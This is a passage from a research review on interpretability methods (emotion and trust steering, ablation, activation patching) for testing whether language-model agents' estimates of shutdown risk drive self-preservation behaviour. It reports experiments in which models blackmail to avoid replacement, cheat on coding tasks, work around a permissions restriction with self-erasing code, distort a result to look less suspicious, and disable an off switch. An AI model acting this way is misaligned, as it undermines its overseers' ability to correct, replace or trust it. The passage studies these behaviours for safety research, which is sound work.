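Peiris argues that the vectors track whether the model has a path to follow, citing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. In coding tasks that the model could not solve honestly, the "desperate" reading rose with each failure and fell when the model found a way forward, even by cheating. In another case, the model attempted a proof that could not succeed. The "desperate" reading fell when the model settled on a trivial approach, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

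That interpretation is reasonable, but the proof is not strong evidence against emotions. People also feel satisfied with a wrong answer when they believe it is right. If the model took its proof to be correct, both hypotheses predict the same readings.

The system card's experiments on destructive actions provide a better argument. Adding vectors for positive emotions made these actions more common and adding vectors for negative emotions made them less common, whereas desperation, a negative emotion, seemed to encourage cheating. Steering toward "paranoia", an emotional state, also had much the same effect as steering toward "perfectionist", a personality trait. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a situation that calls for care. A defender of functional emotions could answer that different emotions encourage different kinds of misbehavior, but Peiris points out that this makes the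 hypothesis hard to refute.

Peiris also argues that a real increase in desperation should have produced visibly desperate behavior. In Anthropic's coding tests, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating as much as subtracting the "calm" vector did, but the model's reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Peiris's argument is weak, because a representation can influence what a model does without influencing how it writes. Anthropic draws this conclusion about emotion vectors from the same result.

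#### The proposed test

Peiris proposes measuring emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed what it had done. In one, it worked around a permissions restriction with code that erased itself. In another, it deliberately widened a confidence interval to make its result look less suspicious. The system card reports SAE features for these episodes but no emotion readings. If the emotion readings are flat while features for concealment and manipulation are active, something outside the emotion vectors matters to the behavior. If the readings rise and fall with those features, the emotional interpretation becomes more plausible.

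Peiris also suggests the reverse comparison, using SAE features on the failed coding tasks. If features associated with cheating activate before the "desperate" reading rises, or at the same time, then desperation is probably a by-product of the situation rather than the cause of the cheating.

These comparisons would show whether developers can rely on emotion readings to detect concealment, but they would be less informative about blackmail. The two behaviors may have different causes, so the internal states behind the readings could drive a model to blackmail someone even if the readings are flat during concealment. The order in which two readings change also does not establish that either underlying state affects behavior.

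Researchers could test the role of shutdown likelihood more directly by measuring the model's shutdown estimate while steering with the "desperate" vector. If Peiris is right, the vector may partly encode the situation of an agent about to be replaced, and adding it should raise the estimate. Researchers could then remove the vector's overlap with a shutdown-likelihood direction and check whether steering still raises the blackmail rate.

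### Trust, koans and other routes to less blackmail

Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, changed how far a model trusts what it reads. They wrote 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies, one that relied on a user's claim the model could not check and one that avoided relying on it. They used 1,800 of these to train a vector for each layer, so that adding the vectors made the trusting reply more likely and subtracting them made the other more likely. They then applied the vectors to every user message and tool result in several safety tests, including blackmail scenarios like Anthropic's.

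Of the six models tested, only Qwen3.5-27B blackmailed often. None of the others did so in more than 8% of runs. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-27B in three versions of the scenario, with 25 runs for each entry. Negative steering strengths reduce trust.

| Threat and goal | −2 | −1 | No steering | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, explicit goal | 8% | 52% | 76% | 92% | 48% |
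| Replacement, no stated goal | 4% | 52% | 64% | 88% | 28% |
| Restriction, explicit goal | 0% | 56% | 76% | 72% | 44% |

Most neighboring entries are too close to distinguish with 25 runs, but the fall from 76% to 8% is far larger than chance would explain. A general breakdown does not explain it either, since the model's score on a set of harmless agent tasks fell only from 74.8% to 70.3% at the same strength. The lower blackmail rates at +2 are another example of an effect that reverses under strong steering.

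Lasnier and colleagues conclude that trust mainly affects whether a model acts on what others ask. This fits the result of a related scenario, where adding trust increased leaks when an outsider asked for confidential documents. Their conclusion does not explain why reducing trust nearly eliminated blackmail, since nobody asks the model to blackmail anyone.

A likely explanation is that the model stopped believing the emails. They are its only evidence that it is about to be replaced, so doubting them may lower its shutdown estimate. That would make this the closest existing experiment to a test of shutdown likelihood. But the emails are also its only evidence of the affair, and if it doubts the affair, it has nothing to use for blackmail, however likely it rates its replacement. It may also judge the whole scenario to be a trick. Researchers could compare these explanations by asking the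 steered model how likely it is to be replaced and how likely the affair is to be real.

The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Without steering, the model blackmailed just as often when the emails threatened to restrict it as when they threatened to replace it, so blackmail did not require the prospect of shutdown. Some models may also not have been acting for themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that, in the original study of these scenarios, models sometimes reasoned about what was valuable to the organization instead of their own interests.

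#### A vector from Zen koans

*Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* reports results for a steering vector with no obvious connection to shutdown, derived from responses to koans, the paradoxical stories and questions that Zen teachers use. Steering Gemma 3 27B with this vector lowered the model's blackmail rate in a shutdown-and-replacement scenario by 46 percentage points. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 2.4 points.

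The study also measured how often the model's responses affirmed self-preservation. The share rose from 11.4% to 61.4% when the researchers ablated the direction for refusing requests. Suppressing a direction for the model's identity as an assistant had a similar effect. The model seems to have learned both directions in the later training that turns it into an assistant, and they normally make such responses less common.

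The koan vector was structurally separate from the representation of self-preservation involved in these effects, so the paper concludes that the vector reduced blackmail through a mechanism involving neither self-preservation nor refusal. Geometric separation is limited evidence for this, because even nearly orthogonal directions can have similar effects. In Yap's agent, such directions moved behavior along a single axis from deferring to acting. If the paper's conclusion is right, though, a 46-point change in a model's response to its replacement may have nothing to do with how the model represents shutdown, so the size of an effect on blackmail doesn't show whether the model's shutdown estimate was involved.

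### A direction taken from the answer

Davaripour's study of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, deals with shutdown more directly. In each shutdown scenario, the model chooses between STOP, which accepts the shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. The process is either the model itself or another program. An equal number of control scenarios involve no shutdown. Davaripour presents every scenario twice, once in each answer order, and calls each presentation a view.

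In the first of the method's two stages, a classifier uses activations from three layers to detect whether a scenario is about shutdown. On 192 new scenarios, it found 72 of the 96 that involved shutdown, a recall of 75%. It also flagged 8 of the 96 controls, so its precision was 90%. The classifier does not estimate how likely shutdown is.

In the second stage, Davaripour steered the model toward STOP. The direction comes from the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

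m = z(KEEP) − z(STOP).

Davaripour computed the gradient of m with respect to the layer 10 activation at the last token of the prompt, which gives the rate at which m changes as each number in the activation increases. To get the steering direction, Davaripour averaged the gradients over 24 training scenarios and both answer orders, then scaled the result to length one. Moving the activations along this direction should favor KEEP, so Davaripour moved them the opposite way.

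The procedure intervened only if the classifier detected shutdown and the model preferred KEEP. It then tried five steering strengths, from 1% to 20% of the activation's length, and used the smallest one that changed the answer to STOP without making the model much less likely to give a valid answer. If none worked, it did not steer the model.

The procedure changed 2 of the 84 held-out views that qualified (2.4%). Across all 192 shutdown views, including those where the model already chose STOP, the number of STOP answers rose from 76 to 78. On a separate validation set, the procedure changed 2 of 39.

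All four changes occurred with the answers in the same order. In each of these scenarios, the model already chose STOP when the order was reversed. The procedure therefore changed only borderline answers that depended on the order of the options, and it never overcame a consistent preference for KEEP.

Both held-out changes involved the model's own shutdown, which accounted for 33 of the 84 views. This is weak evidence that the model treats its own shutdown differently, because two changes placed at random among the 84 views would both land in that group about 15% of the time. With five attempts per view, a random direction might also have changed two borderline answers. Davaripour acknowledges that a fair comparison would need a baseline with the same number of attempts.

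No answers changed in the control scenarios, even in those the classifier had flagged by mistake. However, the procedure accepts only changes from KEEP to STOP, and the control scenarios do not offer those answers. The lack of change is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself affects only decisions about shutdown.

#### Why this direction cannot test a belief

Suppose the procedure had changed all 84 views. It would still not have shown that a belief about shutdown determines the model's choice, because the direction is designed to change the answer. For a small step of size a along a direction *v*, the change in m is approximately

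a × (∇m · *v*),

where ∇m is the gradient. If *v* is the gradient divided by its length, this equals a × |∇m|. The result is positive for any model whose answer depends on its activations at all, whatever those activations represent.

Two toy models illustrate the problem. In both, the activation contains a number *x* that represents the model's estimate of shutdown risk and a number *y* that represents its general tendency to leave processes running.

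| | Model that uses its estimate | Model that ignores its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for KEEP | m = 3*x* + 4*y* | m = 5*y* |
| Gradient | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Change in m from one unit of steering | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Change in the shutdown estimate | 0.6 | 0 |

Steering changes the answer equally in both models, although the second does not use its shutdown estimate. An experimenter who saw only the answers could not tell the models apart. One who also measured the estimate would see it change in the first model, but most of the effect on its answer still comes from the habit. Panickssery and colleagues' vector has a similar weakness because they built it from activations recorded at the answers.

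The gradient is more useful if researchers find the shutdown-likelihood direction without using the model's choices. The gradient's component along that direction then predicts how much a small change in the estimate would change the answer. In the toy example, the direction for *x* is (1, 0), so the component is 3 for the first model and 0 for the second. This prediction holds only near the original activation, so a component of zero would not rule out a threshold further away where the answer changes.

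Davaripour's scenarios would also need to change. In them, the model's answer decides whether the process stops, so the model has no separate chance of shutdown to estimate.

### What researchers have not yet tested

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have steered a graded estimate of shutdown likelihood and then measured an agent's plans. A graded estimate can take intermediate values, such as 10% or 60%, instead of only indicating that shutdown has come up. Most existing studies had other aims, such as reducing harmful behavior or testing whether steering works at all.

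Parts of the missing experiment have been done separately. To check its emotion vectors, Anthropic varied how much of the painkiller Tylenol a user claimed to have taken. The "afraid" reading rose as the dose became dangerous, and the "calm" reading fell. Scherbakov and colleagues found similar responses in three open models to rising doses of Tylenol, ibuprofen and cough syrup. Their vectors hardly responded to a rising count of steps walked, but they had selected the vectors for responding more to doses than to steps. The same method could test a shutdown direction by varying the stated chance of shutdown and, for comparison, the stated chance of something harmless.

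| Part of the test | What existing experiments did | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Built vectors for attitudes, emotions, trust or answers | A direction that follows the probability of shutdown across different wordings and scenarios |
| Manipulation check | Measured behavior, and in some cases general ability | The model's shutdown estimate with and without steering |
| Plans | Counted blackmail, cheating or a choice between two answers | A choice that includes carrying on and saving work, as well as resisting |

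Researchers could fill part of this gap by rerunning the blackmail tests with emails that put the chance of replacement at 10%, 50% or 90%, while keeping the evidence of the affair the same and offering the agent a harmless way to hand over its work. They could then repeat the emotion and trust steering at each level and, in separate copies of the runs, ask the agent to estimate the likelihood of shutdown. If steering changed the blackmail rate but not the estimate, they could rule out shutdown likelihood as the explanation for that effect. If the estimate also changed, they would have a reason to build a steering direction for shutdown likelihood itself and test whether it changes the agent's plans.

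## Removing or replacing the representation

Steering may show that a higher shutdown estimate can change an agent's plans, but not that the estimate shapes those plans in ordinary runs. An agent might disable its off switch when researchers add a strong shutdown signal, but normally disable it because of a general tendency to protect unfinished tasks. To find out whether the agent normally relies on the estimate, researchers have to remove or replace the representation of that estimate in runs where the behavior already occurs.

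Removing a representation tests whether the behavior depends on it (necessity), while adding one tests whether it can produce the behavior (sufficiency). Suppose an agent saves its work in 20% of runs when the prompt puts the risk of shutdown at 10%, and in 80% of runs when the prompt puts it at 90%. If the agent's internal estimate of shutdown risk causes this 60-point gap, removing the estimate should shrink or close it. If the gap stays the same, either the agent is responding to something else in the high-risk prompts or the researchers have not removed the whole estimate.

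Removing a representation reveals little if the model doesn't show the behavior that the representation might cause. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction in 25 open models that separates descriptions of pain from similar text. Adding this direction to a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B raised the share of trials in which the model chose a button that deletes a user's photos from 0% to 75%. Removing the direction had no noticeable effect in 24 of the 25 models, but the paper acknowledges that this null result is weak because the models showed no distress to begin with. Removing an agent's estimate of shutdown risk would be similarly uninformative if the agent makes the same plan at every level of risk.

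### Projecting out a direction

To ablate a direction *v* of length one, researchers replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·*v*)*v*.

In the earlier toy example, the activation (3, 1) has a reading of 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves (1.44, −1.08). The new reading is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0.

Suppose (3, 1) comes from a high-risk prompt and the matching low-risk prompt gives (2.4, 0.2), with a reading of 1.6. Ablation turns this activation into (1.44, −1.08) as well. The two activations differed only along *v*, so later layers now receive the same activation for both prompts. But steering would shift both activations by the same amount and preserve the difference.

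Researchers usually ablate at many layers, because a later layer can write the removed component back. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing the direction at three points in every layer. Researchers can instead edit the model's weights to remove the direction from everything that writes to the residual stream.

Tagliabue and colleagues measured the reading during generation to check whether their ablations had worked. Editing the weights brought it to zero at every layer, but removing a slightly different direction at each layer reduced it by only about 40%. If a plan stayed the same after such a partial removal, that would be very weak evidence that the plan doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of shutdown risk.

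#### Zero or average

Ablating the reading along a shutdown direction to zero can steer the agent hard toward low risk instead of removing its estimate. Suppose the reading rises evenly from 4 at a 10% risk to 8 at a 90% risk. A reading of zero would then correspond to a risk of −70%, which no prompt could produce. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model.

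The alternative is to set the component to its average. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·*v*)*v*,

where μ is the average activation. In the toy example, μ is (2.7, 0.6), and both prompts end up there. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains the advantage: averaging deletes what varies across the prompts and keeps what they share. It is not always gentler, though. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting components to zero did significantly less damage.

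Replacing every estimate with the average still leaves the agent an estimate to act on. Suppose half the prompts imply a 2% risk and half imply 38%, and the agent disables its shutdown switch when its estimate exceeds 10%. Setting every estimate to the average of 20% would make it disable the switch every time. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favors resampling, which substitutes values from other real inputs. In this example, resampling would make the agent disable the switch about half the time on both kinds of prompt, as it should if the prompt no longer determines the estimate.

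Averaging and resampling also make the manipulation check easier to interpret. After averaging, the agent should give about the same shutdown estimate on low-risk and high-risk prompts. If it still answers 10% and 90%, it also represents the risk information elsewhere.

#### Removing a subspace

A model may represent shutdown risk along several directions, perhaps one for a decision by the operators and another for a power failure. Researchers can then remove a subspace, meaning every combination of those directions. If *u*₁ to *u*ₖ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the formula is

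h′ = h − Σ (h·*u*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ.

Overlapping directions need to be made perpendicular first, or the subtraction removes their shared part twice. For example, removing the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the activation (3, 1, 2) should leave (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the original activation's component along each direction instead gives (−1.56, −1.08, 2), which still has a nonzero component along both.

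Removing more directions makes it less likely that part of the estimate survives, but more likely that the model loses something unrelated. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, removed subspaces of up to five dimensions to stop models from refusing requests. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing three or more dimensions made responses less coherent.

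### When removal breaks the model

A case study of Google's Gemma 3 12B shows how easily such damage can be mistaken for a result. The model received the same prompt in every run, a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, and blackmailed the executive in about two-thirds of runs. The researcher looked for differences inside the model between the runs with blackmail and those without.

The researcher trained a probe at each of the model's 48 layers, using 83 runs with blackmail and a matched set without it. At the end of the model's reasoning, the best probe reached an AUROC of about 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the point where the model first identified its leverage, no probe was clearly better than chance. The researcher concludes that the decision forms late, but with only about 180 examples, the probes could have missed a weak early signal.

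The researcher then steered along a "decision direction", the difference between the two groups' average activations. Subtracting this direction at three layers lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise. In an earlier version of the experiment, steering seemed to suppress blackmail, but a random direction of the same size suppressed it just as much.

Ablating the direction at all 48 layers cut the blackmail rate to 0%, but this isn't strong evidence that the direction is necessary for blackmail, because none of the fifteen responses was coherent. Each repeated the same few junk words until the model reached its output limit. Ablating random directions also broke the model for three of the five directions tested.

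One possible cause is that the removed direction overlapped with a component common to all the model's activations. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) traced a similar collapse in half of Gemma-2-9B's outputs to such an overlap. Setting the activations along that direction to their average, instead of zero, might have prevented the collapse, but the Gemma 3 study did not include this test.

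#### Desperate versus calm

The researcher had more success with a direction computed from 20 pairs of sentences. Each pair described the same situation, once in a desperate tone and once in a calm one. The table shows the results of steering along that direction at layer 16.

| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, single strength | 13% | 100% |
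| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, single strength | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. The fall from 67% to 13% is too large to attribute to chance, but with 15 runs per condition, the rise from 67% to 80% is only two more cases of blackmail. Counting only coherent responses would raise the blackmail rate in the desperate condition, since incoherent runs presumably contained no blackmail. But that comparison could also mislead, because the coherent runs may have differed from the incoherent ones in other ways.

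At double strength, calm steering left most responses coherent while random steering made all of them incoherent, so general disruption alone does not explain the calm result. The cleanest result, a 13% blackmail rate with every response coherent, lacks this comparison because the researcher tested no random directions at single strength.

It is also unclear why the desperate-versus-calm direction worked when the decision direction did not, since their cosine similarity was about 0.75. The researcher suggests that either the emotional part matters or the two experiments differed in layer and strength. Even with that similarity, a unit vector along the desperate-versus-calm direction has a component of length √(1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.66 perpendicular to the decision direction. Steering along each direction at the same layer and strength, and then along the perpendicular component alone, would help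 distinguish the explanations.

None of these experiments isolates shutdown likelihood, because every run used the same threat of replacement. Even a clean ablation of the decision direction would have shown only that the model needs to represent its choice in order to make it.

#### Measuring coherence separately

A broken agent cannot blackmail anyone or disable its switch, so a low rate of bad behavior means little unless researchers also check whether the agent still works. Wang and colleagues build this into their score. For each response, M is 1 if the behavior appears and 0 if not, and Q is 1 if the text is coherent and 0 if not. The success rate for ablation is the average of

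(1 − M) × Q.

The ablation that eliminated blackmail in Gemma would score 0 instead of 100%, because Q was 0 every time. A shutdown test should require more than readable text, because a working agent must also make valid tool calls.

### Random directions as a control

Removal can be nondestructive. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied why Meta's Llama 3.3 70B sometimes asks for clarification instead of answering. Llama asked a clarifying question in response to 42 of 100 requests that conflicted mildly with its values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise.

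Jalal-Kamali computed a direction from half the requests and tested it on the other half. Adding it at layer 40 raised the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0%. Jalal-Kamali then ablated the direction at all 80 layers and repeated the experiment with the halves swapped.

| Clarifying questions, out of 50 requests | No ablation | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
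|---|---|---|---|
| First half held out | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second half held out | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The random ablations altered 42 of the 50 responses in one test and 44 in the other, but barely changed how often Llama asked for clarification. The directions computed from the two halves were also similar (cosine similarity 0.82). These results are good evidence that Llama normally relies on the direction, although the remaining 9 and 5 cases show that it is not the only influence.

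One weakness is that the random ablation was probably much smaller than the real one. The two directions had the same length, but what matters is how much of the activation lies along each of them. Llama's activations have 8,192 entries, and a random direction typically captures only about 1/√8,192, or 1%, of an activation's length. A fitted direction can capture far more. A stricter control would measure how far the real ablation moves each activation and move it equally far along a random direction *r*:

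h′ = h − (h·*v*)*r*.

The same arithmetic makes the Gemma 3 result puzzling, because removing 1% or 2% of an activation should rarely make a model produce gibberish. A few extremely large entries in the activations might explain it, and so might an error in the code. Until someone finds the cause, the failed ablation provides little evidence about whether Gemma needs the decision direction.

The number of random directions also matters, because a single one could match the tested direction's effect or fall short of it by chance. Tagliabue and colleagues first compared their pain direction with ten random directions pooled. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the pain direction increased the choice of five harmful buttons by 6 to 39 percentage points more than the random directions did. They later tested 100 random directions individually, and 22 of them matched or exceeded the pain direction's overall effect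 on those buttons. In four other comparisons, where the buttons offered no pain relief, no more than 5 of the 100 matched the pain direction.

Removing a direction that represents a different concept is also a useful control. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) removed the direction for a false answer from a model that had given that answer, which corrected 11 of 25 responses and made 3 worse. Removing a random direction changed 7 responses but corrected none. Removing the direction for an unrelated word also corrected none. A shutdown study could remove a direction for the risk that some other server fails. If this changes the agent's plans as much as removing the direction for its own shutdown risk, the effect is not specific to the agent's own shutdown.

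### Enough to induce, not enough to sustain

Research on refusal shows that a direction can trigger a behavior even when the behavior doesn't normally depend on it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. In Gemma 2 9B, adding any one of them raised the refusal rate across harmful and harmless requests from 50% to at least 92%.

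Removing a single direction usually had much less effect than adding it. Adding the hate-speech direction made Gemma refuse everything, but removing it reversed only 0.4% of the model's refusals of harmful prompts. Removing any single direction reversed at most 14.1% of them, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81.1%.

Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while other refusals continued at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with the mixed test, in which removing the same direction reversed at most 14.1% of refusals in any of the three models. Even so, the success of the mixed direction shows that a failed ablation may only mean that researchers picked the wrong direction.

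A toy example shows how such an asymmetry can arise. Suppose a model refuses when three signals add up to more than 3. Each signal is 2 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Adding 4 to any one signal makes the model refuse harmless requests. Removing any one signal leaves a total of 4 on harmful requests, so the model still refuses them.

The result can also depend on why the model refuses. Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough to induce and suppress refusals that came from safety training. When they told models to refuse every request, even removing five directions did not reliably stop the refusals. Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing, and the ablation damaged Qwen2.5-3B's text.

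A high shutdown estimate, a sense of urgency and a habit of finishing tasks might each be enough to make an agent disable its off switch. If so, removing the shutdown direction from a high-risk run would not change the agent's plan, even though steering along that direction would. The agent may also hold several copies of the estimate. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single SAE feature rarely changed the behavior known to depend on it, partly because the model could recover the same information from other tokens. Later parts of the network can also make up for a missing component, which is called self-repair and can hide the effect of removing it.

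### Patching

Patching replaces a representation with one from another run instead of deleting it. To test whether a high shutdown estimate is necessary for a plan, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Run the agent on a prompt that puts the risk of shutdown at 10%, and save its activations at a chosen layer and token position.
2. Run it on the matching 90% prompt, but overwrite the activations at that layer and position with the saved ones.
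3. Check whether the agent now plans as it does at 10%.
4. Repeat the procedure at other layers and positions.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why patching is more precise than ablation. An activation carries many kinds of information, and deleting it affects the model if any of them matters. Patching between well-matched prompts changes only the information that differs between them. The copied values also tend to be closer to what the model normally computes, because each occurred in a real run.

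Copying in the opposite direction, from the high-risk run into the low-risk one, tests sufficiency. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the high-risk prompt raises the shutdown estimate and includes an urgent deadline, while the low-risk prompt does neither. The table shows what happens when researchers copy only the shutdown estimate.

| The agent disables its switch if | High estimate copied into the low-risk run | Low estimate copied into the high-risk run |
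|---|---|---|
| It expects shutdown and has a deadline | No change, because there is still no deadline | It leaves the switch alone |
| It expects shutdown or has a deadline | It disables the switch | No change, because the deadline is enough |

The plan depends on the estimate in both cases, but either test alone would miss one case. Researchers should therefore copy the representation in both directions.

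#### Whole states and single components

Copying a whole activation can show that something in it matters, but not which feature matters. In an experiment from *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), patching the activation at a repeated name reversed a model's average preference between two names. The paper notes that this result cannot show whether the cause was the repetition, the name itself or some other feature. Similarly, if a high-risk shutdown prompt is also more alarming than the low-risk one, patching activations between them cannot show whether the agent's plan depends on its risk estimate or on how alarming the prompt is.

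Researchers can narrow the change by copying only the component along the shutdown direction. If g is the activation from the low-risk run, the formula is

h′ = h + ((g − h)·*v*)*v*.

With h = (3, 1), g = (5, −1.5) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the readings along *v* are 2.6 for h and 1.8 for g. The patched activation is (2.52, 0.36), which has the low-risk reading of 1.8 but otherwise matches h. Copying all of g would also have brought in every other difference between the prompts.

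*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that even natural values may be incompatible with the rest of the run they are copied into. It recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts and patches of unrelated states. In a shutdown study, one such control is to copy activations between two differently worded prompts that both state a 90% risk. If this changes the plan as much as copying from a 10% prompt does, the disturbance itself may be causing the change.

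#### Patching an agent that reasons

Long reasoning makes patching harder. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They intervened on up to 12 tokens at the end of its reasoning, where they could read how strongly the agent favored one move over the others.

Steering toward a chosen move produced it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Copying a small subspace from a run that led to another move never produced that move, while copying the entire state of the 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The researchers caution that these weak effects do not show that the agent ignores the information. They were also best at reading how decided the agent was, rather than which move it preferred.

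Changing the written reasoning worked far better. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched to it in every case where the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7. It still switched in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

An agent that has written "shutdown at noon is almost certain" can recover that estimate by rereading the sentence, even after researchers patch its activations elsewhere. Researchers may therefore need to patch every position where the risk appears, or intervene before the agent starts to reason. Editing the sentence would be easier, but it would give the agent new evidence, so the test would no longer isolate the effect of the internal estimate.

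## How an intervention can create an effect the model does not normally produce

Patching or steering along a shutdown direction can change an agent's plan even if the plan does not normally depend on the agent's estimate of shutdown risk. The intervention can put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, and later layers will process that state through all their connections, including some that normally carry no signal. The plan may then change through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts. This is a different problem from a direction that also encodes fear or deference, because the inactive pathway encodes nothing on those prompts.

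### A network with three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A network receives a number *x* and multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden neurons. It then multiplies the neurons by the weights (0, 2, 1) and adds up the results:

*x* → (*x*, 0, *x*) → 0 × *x* + 2 × 0 + 1 × *x* = *x*.

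The network copies its input to its output using only the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning its output weight is 0. The second neuron is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input, although it has the largest output weight.

Suppose researchers patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| What they copy | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
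| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Component along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is the sum of the first two neurons, scaled to length one. Its reading is 3.54 in the first run and 0.71 in the second, and the whole difference comes from the disconnected neuron. Patching multiplies the direction by this difference, 2.83, and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the neurons' values. The dormant neuron now has a value of 2, which no input could give it, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third neuron would have produced the same output, but here the third neuron has not changed.

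#### A shutdown estimate that the planner never reads

The same arithmetic can make an agent's plans appear to depend on its shutdown estimate when they normally don't. Suppose the first neuron holds the estimate in tenths, so 1 means 10% and 9 means 90%. The second neuron is 0 on all ordinary prompts, and the third holds the amount of unfinished work, which is 1 in every prompt. The planner uses the same output weights as before, and the agent disables its off switch if the total exceeds 5.

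The 10% prompt gives (1, 0, 1) and the 90% prompt gives (9, 0, 1). The total is 1 in both runs, so the agent does not touch the switch. Patching along the summed direction from the 90% run into the 10% run adds (4, 4, 0) and gives (5, 4, 1). This raises the total to 9, and the agent disables the switch.

Neither a manipulation check nor a random-direction control would reveal the mistake. The agent's estimate has risen from 10% to 50%, so the manipulation check would pass. Patches along random directions have an average effect of zero in this network, so the summed direction would seem to have a special effect. Copying the entire activation from the 90% run would reveal the mistake, because it gives (9, 0, 1) and the total stays at 1.

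The result depends on how researchers find the direction. A difference of means between the two prompts gives (1, 0, 0), and patching along it doesn't change the plan. A search for any direction that changes the plan will find one that includes some of the second neuron, which is normally dormant. Steering can activate that neuron even without such a search. If a small error tilts the direction to about (0.98, 0.2, 0), steering with a strength of 20 adds 4 to the dormant neuron. The agent then disables its switch, while its shutdown estimate rises to an impossible 206%.

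### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to finish sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names as the giver. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then says that John gave some milk to someone, the right answer is Mary. Earlier research had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 records the position of the repeated name, and that attention in later layers uses it to pick the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two steps but seemed to contribute little.

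Makelov and colleagues looked for the position record with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer in the way a hypothesis predicts. They trained one direction on the neurons of the layer 8 feed-forward block and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of 100% leaves the model with no preference on average, and a negative number means the patch strengthened the preference.

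| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward block, patching the direction cut the preference nearly in half, but patching the whole block slightly increased it. The block has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected from the residual stream. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect, which would be strange if the model were using that direction.

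Two more checks support this interpretation. The order of the names changed the disconnected part of the activations much more than the connected part, as in the toy network. The researchers also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, although random weights cannot contain a mechanism the model learned for this task. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the main result, because they tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

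They expect every feed-forward block between two communicating parts of a model to contain such a direction, so they recommend patching the residual stream, which everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through.

### Whether such an effect is an illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda call the feed-forward result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see such effects as facts about the geometry of representations. Activations vary in many directions as the input changes, and those directions need not be perpendicular to the ones that later layers ignore. On this view, a direction that combines the two may reveal latent causal structure, and methods should be able to find it.

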